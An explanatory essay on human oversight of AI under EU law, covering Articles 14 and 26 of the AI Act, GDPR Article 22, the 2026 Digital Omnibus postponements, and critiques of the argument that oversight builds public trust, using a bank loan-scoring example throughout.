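# Human oversight requirements in AI regulation: justifications and critiques

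## What European law requires of human overseers

In AI regulation, human oversight means that a person assigned by an organisation monitors an AI system and intervenes to reduce the risks of its use. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires such oversight for many consequential uses of AI. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions apply in stages.

Suppose a woman asks her bank for a loan. The bank uses scoring software from an outside company. The software takes in her income, debts and payment history, produces a low score and recommends a refusal. A loan officer sees the score and the recommendation, can open the file behind them, and makes the decision.

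Under the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the software company is the provider, because it developed the system and markets it under its own name. The bank is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority. A bank that wrote its own scoring software and put it to use under its own name would be both.

The software is also a high-risk AI system, which means that it belongs to one of the classes on which the Act places its main duties. Some of those classes are sensitive uses, which the legislators listed in Annex III of the Act. Others consist of AI in products that EU safety law already covers, and Annex I lists the relevant product laws. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses, and AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example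 of a high-risk product component. Credit scoring is on the list for the reason in *Recital 58*: a score determines a person's access to financial resources or essential services. (Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own.)

An officer who takes part in every decision is a human in the loop. She would be on the loop if the bank let the software grant and refuse small loans by itself while she watched the decisions and stepped in when something looked wrong.

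In either position, she can trust the software too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, as when she confirms the refusal without opening the file. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is better than one's own judgment. For example, she might grant the loan because the applicant made a good impression, although the software predicts defaults better than she does.

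A bank officer's oversight is meaningful if she has the knowledge, time and authority to change the result. It is nominal if she is formally part of the process but has no real influence on the result, perhaps because the bank allows her a minute per file or her managers discourage overrides. Oversight is effective if it measurably reduces the likelihood or severity of harm. Meaningful oversight is not always effective, since an officer with ample time and authority may still make the bank's decisions worse.

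Trust is a person's attitude toward something they rely on, and trustworthiness is the quality that makes it deserve that trust. The applicant may trust the bank's procedure because she has heard that a person reviews every refusal. But if the officer never opens a file, having an officer doesn't make the procedure more trustworthy. The applicant's trust is warranted when it is based on how trustworthy the procedure actually is and would fall if the procedure got worse.

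### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 is the Act's central provision on oversight. Its wording has not changed since 2024, although the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended dozens of other provisions. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which follows the consolidated Act as at 27 July 2026, has five paragraphs.

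Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and build high-risk systems, including the interface between human and machine, so that people can effectively oversee them for as long as they are in use. Article 26 governs whether anyone at the bank actually does so. None of the 68 definitions in the Act as adopted covers "human oversight" or "effectively", and the technical standards that might fill the gap are mostly still missing.

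Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so under that definition oversight achieves this aim when it makes harm less likely or less serious. The aim covers both the use the provider intended and misuse the provider could reasonably foresee, such as a branch using a score designed for consumer loans to set the terms of small business credit.

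Paragraph 2 also makes oversight especially important where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, which concern risk management, data quality, documentation and record-keeping, transparency towards deployers, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the loan case, the provider should have tested the software for errors and bias before the officer sees a score. Her role is to catch what the tests missed, which presumably includes the harder cases.

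Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For the loan software, a built-in measure might be a screen that shows which factors lowered the score, and a measure for the bank might be a rule that a second officer reviews refusals close to the threshold. Article 14 does not use the phrases "in the loop" or "on the loop". Outside the biometric rule in paragraph 5, providers and deployers can choose either arrangement, as long as it suits the risk.

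Paragraph 4 is the most concrete. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. The loan officer might need to know that the score is unreliable for people with short credit histories;
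- (b) remain aware of the possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically, which the Act calls automation bias, in particular where the system supplies information or recommendations for a human decision;
- (c) interpret the output correctly with the tools and methods available, for example by knowing whether a score of 640 expresses a probability of default or a rank among applicants;
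- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or interrupt it, with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Items (a) and (c) concern knowledge, and (d) and (e) concern power over the system. Item (b) instead concerns the overseer's own psychology. Its requirement is modest, because the provider only has to enable the officer to stay aware of automation bias, and a system can comply even if she does not resist that bias. No item addresses algorithm aversion, and item (d) covers the power to override without mentioning the harm that a mistaken override can do.

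Item (b) also shows that a system can be high-risk even if it only makes recommendations and a person makes the decision. The drafters singled out such systems as the ones where automation bias most needs attention. Having an officer sign every refusal therefore does not exempt the bank from the oversight rules.

Only paragraph 5 sets a minimum number of overseers. It covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. (Unlocking a phone with one's own face doesn't count, because the phone only checks that the user is its owner.) The law requires human-in-the-loop oversight here, since a deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately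 verified and confirmed it.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* justifies the two-person check by the significant consequences an incorrect match can have for a person. To keep the burden light, it allows the two people to come from one organisation or several, and one of them may be the person operating the system. It can be enough for the system to log their separate checks automatically.

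The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate in that setting. Even then, Article 26(10) bars police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the output of a system that identifies people after the event, for instance from recorded footage. Police who use such a system to search for a particular suspect or convicted person must also obtain authorisation from a judicial or comparable authority, at the latest within 48 hours. They do not need this authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts linked to the offence.

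Recital 73 goes somewhat further than the article it explains. Where appropriate, oversight measures should guarantee that the system has built-in operational constraints it cannot override and that it responds to its human operator. The system should also have mechanisms that guide and inform the overseer about whether, when and how to intervene. For the loan officer, this would mean something like an alert that a particular score deserves a second look, rather than only a stop button.

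### The duties of the organisation that uses the system

Article 14 makes oversight possible, but deployers must staff it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must use a high-risk system according to its instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The article does not explicitly mention time, although overseers cannot exercise meaningful oversight without it. It would be strange not to read time into "support". Deployers otherwise remain free to organise their own staff and activities when carrying out the measures the provider has indicated.

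The Omnibus weakened a related duty. The 2024 text of Article 4 of the Act required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. Since July 2026 they need only take measures to support its development, and the European Parliament and Council added that nobody has to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The competence requirement for overseers in Article 26 has not changed. According to recital 91 of the Act, that competence includes an adequate level of AI literacy, so a bank must still make sure the loan officer has it, even though its duty towards staff in general is now weaker.

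Deployers must also monitor the system's operation. If they have reason to think using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and, without undue delay, tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for such products). After a serious incident, they must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A bank that complies with the internal governance rules of financial services law is treated as having met the basic monitoring duty, but not the duty to assign a competent overseer.

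Some deployers, including public bodies and certain banks and insurers, must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. Recital 96 lists human oversight arrangements and procedures for complaints and redress among the measures that such an assessment can lead to.

Before employers start using a high-risk system at the workplace, they must tell workers and their representatives. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to the system. Under recital 93, this notice should also include the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation. Neither the notice requirements nor the recital mentions the overseer, so a loan applicant can learn that software scored her without learning whether anyone reviewed the score.

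### Where the word "trust" appears

The Act mentions trust in its statement of purpose but not in its oversight rule. Recital 1 lists the uptake of "human centric and trustworthy" AI as one of the Act's purposes, and Article 1 has nearly the same words in binding form. Both use "trustworthy" to describe AI systems. In recital 6, the legislators refer to trust itself, citing "the need to build trust" as a reason for developing AI and its regulation in line with the Union's values. Human-centric AI is the European policy principle, which predates the Act, that AI should serve people and respect their dignity, autonomy and rights.

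Recital 27 links oversight to this language by recalling seven non-binding principles from the 2019 ethics guidelines of an expert group appointed by the Commission. One of them, "human agency and oversight", means that AI serves people as a tool, respects their dignity and autonomy, and functions in a way that humans can appropriately control and oversee. Together, the principles are meant to help make AI trustworthy and ethically sound.

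The words "trust" and "trustworthy" do not appear in Article 14. Its stated aim is to reduce risks, and nothing in the text makes a provider's compliance depend on how applicants, patients or citizens feel about the system. The article comes closest to discussing trust in item (b), on automation bias, which addresses excessive trust. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes automation bias in the Act as overtrust in AI outputs. The Act's own term is "over-reliance", which refers to what the officer does with the score, not how she feels about it.

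### The older rule on solely automated decisions

The loan applicant already has separate protection under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. She has the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. *AI human oversight*, a compliance guide from safeaipro, quotes this wording and gives the refusal of a loan as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, authorised by EU or national law, or based on her explicit consent. If the bank relies on the contract or her consent, she can still demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

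Article 22 gives individuals a right against whoever makes decisions about them. It applies to any automated processing of personal data with a serious enough result, whether or not the software is high-risk or even counts as AI. Article 14 instead sets a requirement for product design, and it also covers high-risk systems that make no decisions about individuals, such as a safety component in a transport network.

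The GDPR and the AI Act also treat the human differently. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions in which no human takes a real part. Once the loan officer genuinely decides, the decision is no longer "solely" automated and the right no longer applies, though how much she must contribute is disputed. The AI Act instead imposes duties that apply when she is involved, requiring the provider to equip her for the task and the bank to choose and support her. If the bank removed her and let the software refuse loans alone, both laws would apply, because Article 2(7) and recital 10 of the Act preserve data protection rights.

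### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 binds the bank or its software supplier. Both articles were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Omnibus because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Annex III classes, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018, so for the coming year it is the main rule on human involvement that a refused applicant can invoke.

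Secondary sources differ on when the EU adopted the Omnibus. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by Tristan Marcelin last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. That date cannot be right, because Parliament's record of its vote, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), is dated 16 June. According to the Official Journal, the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, which EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists as the date of signature. It was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

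Many high-risk systems will remain exempt from the Act's duties even after these start to apply in December 2027. Under the amended Article 111(2), the duties apply to high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. One unit on the market or in service before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same model. If the software company lawfully sells its scoring system to a single bank in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model unchanged, and its customers can keep using it, without the oversight duties. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

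The European Parliament and Council also allowed exceptions to Article 14 for AI in products. Where product law already gives equivalent or better protection, the Commission can limit the application of specific requirements, including those on human oversight, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. Article 14 no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These changes do not affect credit scoring or the other Annex III uses.

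Comparable duties exist outside the EU. The Council of Europe, a separate and larger organisation, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must adopt transparency and oversight requirements suited to the context and its risks. In the United States, California's privacy agency completed rules in September 2025 for businesses that use technology to make significant decisions about people without human involvement. Businesses must comply from January 2027. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer can interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This makes the Californian rule closer to Article 22 GDPR than to Article 14.

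## The argument that human oversight builds public trust

The European Commission used the word "trust" repeatedly in the policy papers that led to Article 14, although the article itself does not contain it. Most people cannot check an AI system for themselves. The Commission reasoned that they are more likely to use AI if they trust it, and more likely to trust it if it respects their rights and stays under human control.

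### From the 2018 strategy to the AI Act

The Commission published its first AI strategy in April 2018. It wanted to increase Europe's technological capacity and the use of AI across the economy, prepare for social and economic change, and create a suitable ethical and legal framework. In *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, Griesel and Matschak (2025) trace the idea of oversight from this strategy onwards. They find that the strategy does not use the term "human oversight", although the Commission already wanted people to be able to retrace how a system had reached a decision.

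The first detailed treatment came from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose principles recital 27 of the Act recalls. The group released a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and published the final version, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), on 8 April 2019. The guidelines describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements for it. The first is human agency and oversight. The others concern reliability and security, the protection of personal data, openness about how a system works, fair treatment of different groups, effects on society and the environment, and accountability.

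The group wanted oversight to keep AI from undermining human autonomy or causing other harm. It added a third arrangement, "human-in-command", to those in which a person is in the loop or on the loop. Under this arrangement, someone oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its economic and social effects, and can decide not to use it at all. The group wrote that having a person in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable", and that where people can exercise less oversight, developers should test more and organisations should govern the system more strictly.

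The group discussed trust separately, warning that AI systems and the people behind them must be demonstrably worthy of trust. Otherwise, it wrote, "unwanted consequences may ensue and their uptake might be hindered", and society would lose the benefits of AI. The legal scholar Riikka Koulu (2020) examines this passage in *Human Control over Automation*.

On the same day, the European Commission endorsed the seven requirements in its own policy paper, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which calls trust "a prerequisite to ensure a human-centric approach to AI". This is odd, because one would expect trust to follow from a human-centric approach. A few paragraphs later the Commission did put it that way, writing that developers should put people at the centre of AI and so make it worthy of the public's trust. It added that applying the technology unreflectively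 would lead to bad decisions and make citizens reluctant to accept or use it. The Commission called ethical AI "a win-win proposition" because respect for fundamental rights is essential in itself, and it also helps public acceptance and gives European companies a brand to sell.

The guidelines were voluntary. Access Now, a digital rights organisation whose European policy manager sat on the expert group, supported their values but, in *Laying down the law on AI*, called the guidelines only a first step. The Commission soon had its own reason to go further. More than 350 organisations tested the group's checklist in the second half of 2019, and their feedback showed that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight.

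The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) contains the fullest version of the trust argument. The Commission proposed two "ecosystems", one of excellence (research, skills and investment) and one of trust (regulation). It called building the ecosystem of trust "a policy objective in itself", which should give citizens the confidence to take up AI and give companies and public bodies the legal certainty to innovate. It wrote that lack of trust was "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI", along with lack of investment and skills. It gave no source for this claim, although much of the argument depends on it.

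Human oversight was one of the requirements the Commission considered for high-risk systems. Trustworthy, ethical and human-centric AI, it wrote, "can only be achieved by ensuring an appropriate involvement by human beings". It described four forms that this could take:

- a person reviews and validates the output before it takes effect, as when only a human may reject an application for social security benefits;
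- the output takes effect at once but a person can review it afterwards, as when software rejects a credit card application;
- a person monitors the system while it runs and can stop it, as with a stop button in a driverless car;
- designers build limits into the system, so that a driverless car stops in poor visibility, for example.

The last form involves no overseer while the system is in use, so the Commission used "oversight" to mean more than a person monitoring the system.

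The research organisation GovAI supported the plan in its response to the *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. It argued that accidents and misuse could undermine the trust the European AI industry needs to flourish, and that trustworthy technology would make the industry more competitive in the long term.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In a plan from the same year, cited by Griesel and Matschak, the Commission wrote that AI should never be a stand-alone decision-maker in law enforcement, migration or asylum. The Act contains no rule that general. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, finds three reasons for human oversight in the proposal. First, people are supposed to make AI systems perform better and more safely. Second, they are supposed to protect values such as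 dignity and accountability. The third reason is to create trust in AI among EU citizens, which was the proposal's overarching aim.

The economic half of the argument remains in recital 1 of the final Act, which includes the aim of promoting the "uptake" of human-centric and trustworthy AI.

### The argument step by step

In neither the 2019 communication nor the White Paper did the Commission spell out how an overseer would make people trust a system. In the passages on oversight, it gave the protection of autonomy and the prevention of harm as the purpose, and it expected trust to come from the regulatory framework as a whole. Put together from these passages, the argument for oversight in particular has six steps:

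1. Many people fear AI that nobody controls. (Empirical; see "Whether human involvement raises public trust in AI".)
2. A competent person with the power to override a system makes it less dangerous, and also shows that someone answers for what it does. (The claim about danger is empirical; see "Whether human overseers correct errors and discrimination". The claim about answering for the system is partly normative, because it depends on what answering for a decision requires; see "Reasons for human oversight that do not depend on trust".)
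3. People therefore trust the system more. (Empirical; see "Whether human involvement raises public trust in AI".)
4. People who trust AI use it more. (Empirical; see "The objection that trust is the wrong aim for an oversight rule".)
5. Wider use brings economic and social benefits. (Empirical, apart from the question of what counts as a benefit and who should receive it.)
6. The law should therefore require human oversight. (Normative; see "The objection that trust is the wrong aim for an oversight rule".)

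The European Commission wrote that citizens fear "being left powerless in defending their rights and safety" when organisations know far more than they do about the algorithms being used. GovAI cited evidence that most Europeans want AI to be carefully managed. This evidence supports regulation, but people can want careful management without caring whether it involves an overseer, a test or a ban.

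The second step has an intuitive basis in the White Paper. The Commission conceded that people are biased too, but said the same bias in an AI system could affect far more people "without the social control mechanisms that govern human behaviour". If a loan officer turned down everyone from one district, her colleagues or manager might notice, but software that did the same in every branch would have no colleagues to notice it. The bank can restore some of this control by assigning a person to watch the software, but only if that person notices such patterns, which is harder when seeing one file at a time.

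Either of the two claims in the second step can also be true without the other. An officer whose name is on every refusal gives the applicant someone to complain to, even if she never catches an error. An engineer who corrects the model may prevent many wrong refusals without any applicant knowing she exists.

The third step is difficult because applicants can respond only to oversight they know about, and the bank need not tell an applicant that anyone reviews her score. If it doesn't, Article 14 can affect her trust only indirectly. She or people she knows may get fewer bad decisions, or she may have heard that the law regulates such systems. The Commission seems to have relied mainly on people knowing about the regulation. It wrote in the White Paper that "a clear European regulatory framework would build trust among consumers and businesses" and so speed up the use of AI.

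The fourth step assumes that people have a choice. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, object that members of the public mostly do not adopt AI themselves. Organisations adopt it and apply it to them, often without their knowledge. On this view, public distrust won't hold back the market, because people cannot refuse a technology built into most of the services they need. Our loan applicant might not find a bank without scoring software.

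A defender can answer that banks and public agencies do choose which systems to buy, and that they hesitate to buy ones that might cause a scandal or a lawsuit. The Commission had businesses in mind as well as consumers. This answer partly supports the fourth step, but it relies mainly on organisations' fear of trouble, and the applicant's own trust matters only to the extent that her anger could harm them. The step is more convincing for a patient who can decline an AI-assisted scan than for someone applying for a loan, a job or a benefit. This is a problem for a trust-based defence of Article 14, since many of the sensitive uses in Annex III are like the second case.

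The fifth step depends on the second. Wider use of a scoring system is a benefit if the system scores people well, but it increases the harm if the system scores them badly. So even someone who cares only about economic growth needs overseers, or something else, to improve the systems. If overseers only made people feel better about the systems, the argument would support wider use of bad software as well as good.

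### Trust as a by-product and trust as a goal

The argument has two versions, which differ in the regulator's aim. In the more modest version, the aim is safety and respect for rights. If AI systems become safer, people will probably trust them more, which is a welcome by-product. Even if people remain suspicious of a safe system, the rule has achieved its purpose.

In the more ambitious version, the regulator aims at trust directly. According to Laux, people's trust will probably correlate with how safe AI is and how it affects their values, but from a regulatory perspective trust is "an end in itself", because people who trust a technology are more likely to use it and so release its economic and social potential. Both Laux and the Commission, with its phrase "policy objective in itself", describe trust as a separate target that the regulator has a reason to pursue even when safety alone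 doesn't produce it. That reason is still what trust leads to, rather than trust being good for its own sake.

The ambitious version of the argument rests on the point that a useful technology does not help people who avoid it. Suppose a hospital that screens 2,000 women would find 10 cancers with radiologists alone and 12 with the help of software. If 400 of the women stay away because they distrust the software, and their risk is the same as the others', the hospital will find about 9.6 cancers on average, slightly fewer than if it had not used the software and all the women had come. Improving the software further would not bring the 400 back unless they heard about the improvement and believed it.

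Knowles and Richards explain why improvements in AI safety are mostly invisible to the public. People have neither the expertise nor the time to assess each AI system they encounter, and they often cannot tell that they have encountered one. They instead trust institutions, partly because of how the institutions' representatives behave towards them. A patient who has not read the clinical trials trusts medicine partly because of how doctors conduct themselves. This explanation could be extended to human oversight, since the radiologist who signs a screening result or the loan officer who can explain a refusal also represents an institution to the public. Knowles and Richards, however, use it to support a different proposal. They hold that representatives must be visibly subject to enforced rules, and they attribute public trust to audits, documentation and sanctions. They do not argue that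 a human in the loop would be enough.

The screening example also shows the danger in the ambitious version. A radiologist who signed every result without looking might bring the 400 women back, and they would benefit because the software is good. But her signature would reassure them just as well if the software were bad. Laux cites an experiment suggesting that people initially trust AI more if told that a human is in the loop, and warns that this trust is misplaced and may harm them if the human's oversight is ineffective. So the regulator needs to establish that a system deserves trust before encouraging people to trust it. The ambitious version is reasonable with that condition, though most of the protection comes from the condition itself.

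Article 14 as adopted fits the modest version better, since its aim is to reduce risks and not to reassure anyone.

### What "human-centric" adds

The trust argument alone would allow a company to win trust in any way that works, but the human-centric principle limits how it may do so. In the 2019 communication, the European Commission described AI as "not an end in itself, but a tool that has to serve people", with human well-being as the ultimate aim. AI should enhance people's abilities instead of replacing them, and it should not limit or misguide their autonomy. The expert group said that AI systems should not, among other things, unjustifiably coerce, deceive, manipulate or "herd" people.

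This rests on the idea of dignity, which holds that a person's own interests and reasons count and that others may not treat her merely as a means to their ends. A loan applicant is therefore more than a source of repayments to the bank or a potential adopter of AI whose confidence the Commission would like to raise. If the bank employed officers to reassure applicants but gave the officers no real say in the decisions, it would be deceiving applicants about who decides. That would be objectionable even if the reassurance worked and the software was accurate.

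The expert group put human agency and human oversight in one requirement, but they are different things. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) describes agency as the broad idea that people should control the important parts of their lives. Oversight is one specific way to support agency, in which people observe and interpret how AI systems operate, and intervene. In the loan case, though, the decision affects the applicant's life while the bank's officer oversees the system, and "human-centric" could refer to either of them. If the bank lets the officer override a score, the officer gains control, but the applicant gains some only if she can put her case to the officer or contest a refusal afterwards.

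Critics find the principle of human-centric AI too vague to decide cases, and the White Paper partly supports their view. In it, the Commission suggested that only a human should reject an application for social security benefits, but that software could reject a credit card application if a person could review the rejection later. Both arrangements were supposed to be human-centric. The difference is sensible because someone who loses benefits may be unable to pay for food, but this justification depends on the size of the harm, not on the idea of putting people at the centre. The principle is equally unhelpful for judging fully automated small loans. It can be used to support them because customers get a fast and cheap decision, or to oppose them because a customer may want to explain a missed payment to somebody.

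Defenders reply that principles are not meant to decide cases alone, but to guide the interpretation of rules with open wording. Articles 14 and 26 contain many such terms, including "effectively", "appropriate and proportionate" and "necessary support". If a bank allowed its officers a minute per file, a court could read "necessary support" in the light of recital 27, under which people must be able to appropriately control and oversee AI, and conclude that a minute is too little. The principle helps much less where human interests conflict, for instance where officers' overrides give some applicants a sympathetic hearing but make the bank's decisions less accurate overall. Both interests can be called "human-centric", so someone still has to decide which matters more.

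### Koulu's reading of the policy documents

Koulu used a method from policy studies to examine the 2018 strategy, the expert group's guidelines and the 2019 communication. The method involves starting with a proposed solution and working out what problem it implies. Koulu therefore asked what policymakers must think is wrong with AI if they propose human oversight.

Koulu identifies two problems, that AI threatens human autonomy and that people might not use it. In the guidelines, Koulu argues, the crucial problem is that "applications would not be used", and the remedy is more trustworthiness. The policymakers thus regarded AI as both a good that the law should promote and a danger that it should restrain. Human oversight seemed to address both problems. Koulu objects that the three documents do not reflect decades of research on how people work with machines, which had already shown that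 human control over automation often fails in practice. The documents rest instead on the assumption that one can cleanly separate what humans do from what machines do and then put the humans in charge. Koulu also asks whether it is fair to make overseers responsible for the ethics of systems they can barely control.

Part of Koulu's argument goes too far. The guidelines' sentence about hindered uptake mentions "unwanted consequences" first, so the expert group was worried about harm as well as low uptake. Koulu's reading fits the White Paper better, since there the Commission named lack of trust as a main obstacle to uptake. Koulu also writes that the group's proposal implies that ethical AI needs only human control. But oversight was one of seven requirements, and Griesel and Matschak rightly stress that the group always treated it as one component among several, and one that more testing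 could partly replace.

The complaint about neglected research was stronger, at least in 2020. Legislators have since taken up some of that research in Article 14's provision on automation bias. Koulu also warned that it becomes harder to question whether oversight works at all once lawmakers turn it into rights and duties, as the EU has now done.

In a second article, *Proceduralizing control and discretion* (2020), Koulu gives mostly practical reasons why oversight appeals to lawmakers despite its limits, and extends the analysis to the White Paper. Legal institutions already organise decisions around human decision-makers, so adding an overseer changes little. Engineers can build the requirement into software fairly easily, and an inspector can check it, because digital records show that a person was there and pressed the button or ticked the box. The records don't show whether that person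 protected anyone. Koulu finds that the Commission proposed oversight as the main safeguard after a system is in use, but didn't specify what has to happen between the system and the overseer for the safeguard to be meaningful. The danger is that oversight becomes "a value in itself", an empty procedure that justifies automation without protecting fundamental rights.

This bears on the second and third steps of the trust argument. Oversight attracts regulators because it is familiar, visible and easy to document. These features are also the most likely to reassure the public, and a nominal overseer has all of them. Koulu still sees value in human decision-makers, who can use discretion where a rule would produce an absurd or disproportionate result and can give the person affected the sense that someone has heard her. Koulu wants lawmakers to work out what such contributions require of an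 overseer, and to judge oversight by whether it provides them.

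## Reasons for human oversight that do not depend on trust

Human oversight might be useful even if it made no difference to how much people trust AI. For example, a loan officer who reviews the results of a bank's scoring software might catch mistakes, listen to objections or answer for the decision. All of this could help an applicant who distrusted the bank as much as before.

### Nine roles for a human

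In *Humans in the Loop*, the American legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify nine roles for which lawmakers might require a human. They don't consider the list complete, and one person often fills several roles at once.

| Role | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correction: catch errors and bias, or adapt the output to an unusual case | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions, because the patient refuses them on religious grounds | The person may add errors of her own |
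| Resilience: take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot takes control when the autopilot sends the plane into a nosedive | Skills fade when people rarely use them |
| Justification: give reasons | An official explains why a prisoner did not get parole | The official may invent the reasons afterwards |
| Dignity: treat the person affected as a person | A judge decides on a prison sentence | Presence alone may be an empty gesture |
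| Accountability: answer for the result | A doctor has the final say over a software recommendation | Blame can fall on someone without power |
| Stand-in: show that somebody has done something about the risk | A reviewer ticks a box | The symbol may replace real protection |
| Friction: slow the system down | A trader must approve each trade that an algorithm proposes | Useful decisions become slower too |
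| "Warm body": preserve a job | A driver stays in an automated truck | The people whom the system affects may pay for it, for example through more accidents |
| Interface: help people use the system | A tax adviser enters a client's data and explains the result | The client may think that the adviser decides |

A case from Michigan shows why correction is the most obvious of these roles. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. The software flagged people and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check. If no answer came, it charged them with fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, without any human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these findings were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% were wrong. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the reviewers don't necessarily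 deserve credit for the whole difference, and 44% is still a terrible error rate. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination. (For more systematic evidence, see "Whether human overseers correct errors and discrimination".)

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, is probably the most famous example of a person stopping a failure. In 1983 an early warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Petrov decided it was probably a false alarm and, against orders, did not respond with force. But distrust of machines can cause accidents. Crootof and colleagues describe the captain of the destroyer USS John McCain, who used a glitchy navigation system in manual mode without knowing that this disabled some of its safeguards. In 2017 the ship collided with another vessel and ten sailors died.

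A person who suits one oversight role may be useless in another. An officer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. An officer who explains refusals needs insight into how the software produced them but, as Crootof and colleagues point out, doesn't need the power to change them. An officer who is there only to take the blame needs neither the power to change results nor insight into the software.

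A rule that requires a human without naming a role is hard to assess, because a regulator can't tell whether it has succeeded without knowing which role the legislators had in mind. Suppose a bank's officer changes none of the 5,000 recommendations she sees in a year. If her role was to correct errors, she has failed, unless the software made none. If it was to explain refusals to customers, she may have done it very well. If it was to slow down lending, the regulator would have to measure how long each loan took, not how often she overrode the software.

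Article 14's stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Crootof and colleagues found the same aim in the 2021 draft and read it as a mixture of correction and dignity. Regulators can count injuries, but it is much less clear how they would verify that an overseer has protected a fundamental right. People disagree about what fairness and discrimination mean, and there is no obvious reason why one officer's view should prevail. Crootof and colleagues also criticised the draft for not requiring organisations that use AI to train overseers or give them authority. Article 26 of the final Act does require this, but it does not resolve how regulators would verify that overseers protect fundamental rights.

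The arguments from dignity, contestability and accountability are each supposed to justify oversight even where it doesn't reduce the number of errors. If an officer who approves every output would satisfy one of these arguments, that argument supports only nominal oversight.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness for banks. Bank employees formally made the loan decisions, but they systematically relied on the score and never contested it, according to *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), an analysis for the French data protection authority. The Court therefore treated the score itself as an automated decision.

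### Dignity

According to the argument from dignity, an institution wrongs a person if it judges her by a process that cannot recognise her as a person. A bank's scoring software, for example, processes only an applicant's "data shadow", such as the record of her income and debts. If the bank decides on that basis alone, it treats her as an object, even if the decision is correct.

The argument from dignity draws on Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. Huq (2020) notes in *A Right to a Human Decision* that this rule has had legal consequences in Germany. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a provision that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances, because this would treat people as objects and deprive them of their rights. The case shows that dignity can outweigh a calculation of lives saved, although it did not involve software.

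Criminal sentencing is probably the best example involving AI. Crootof and colleagues think judges might deserve a central role in sentencing even if software predicted reoffending more accurately. Shooting down an incoming missile is different because the target is not a person who could be owed a human decision.

In the strong version of the argument, the mere presence of a human shows respect, while in the weak version the human must do something for the person affected, such as consider her circumstances or let her contest the decision.

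Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson's article on "role-reversible judgment" offers a reason for the strong version. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the article's argument is that democratic values require that anyone who dispenses justice could also have to face the laws they apply. A judge can end up on trial and a loan officer can need a loan, but software can't be in either position.

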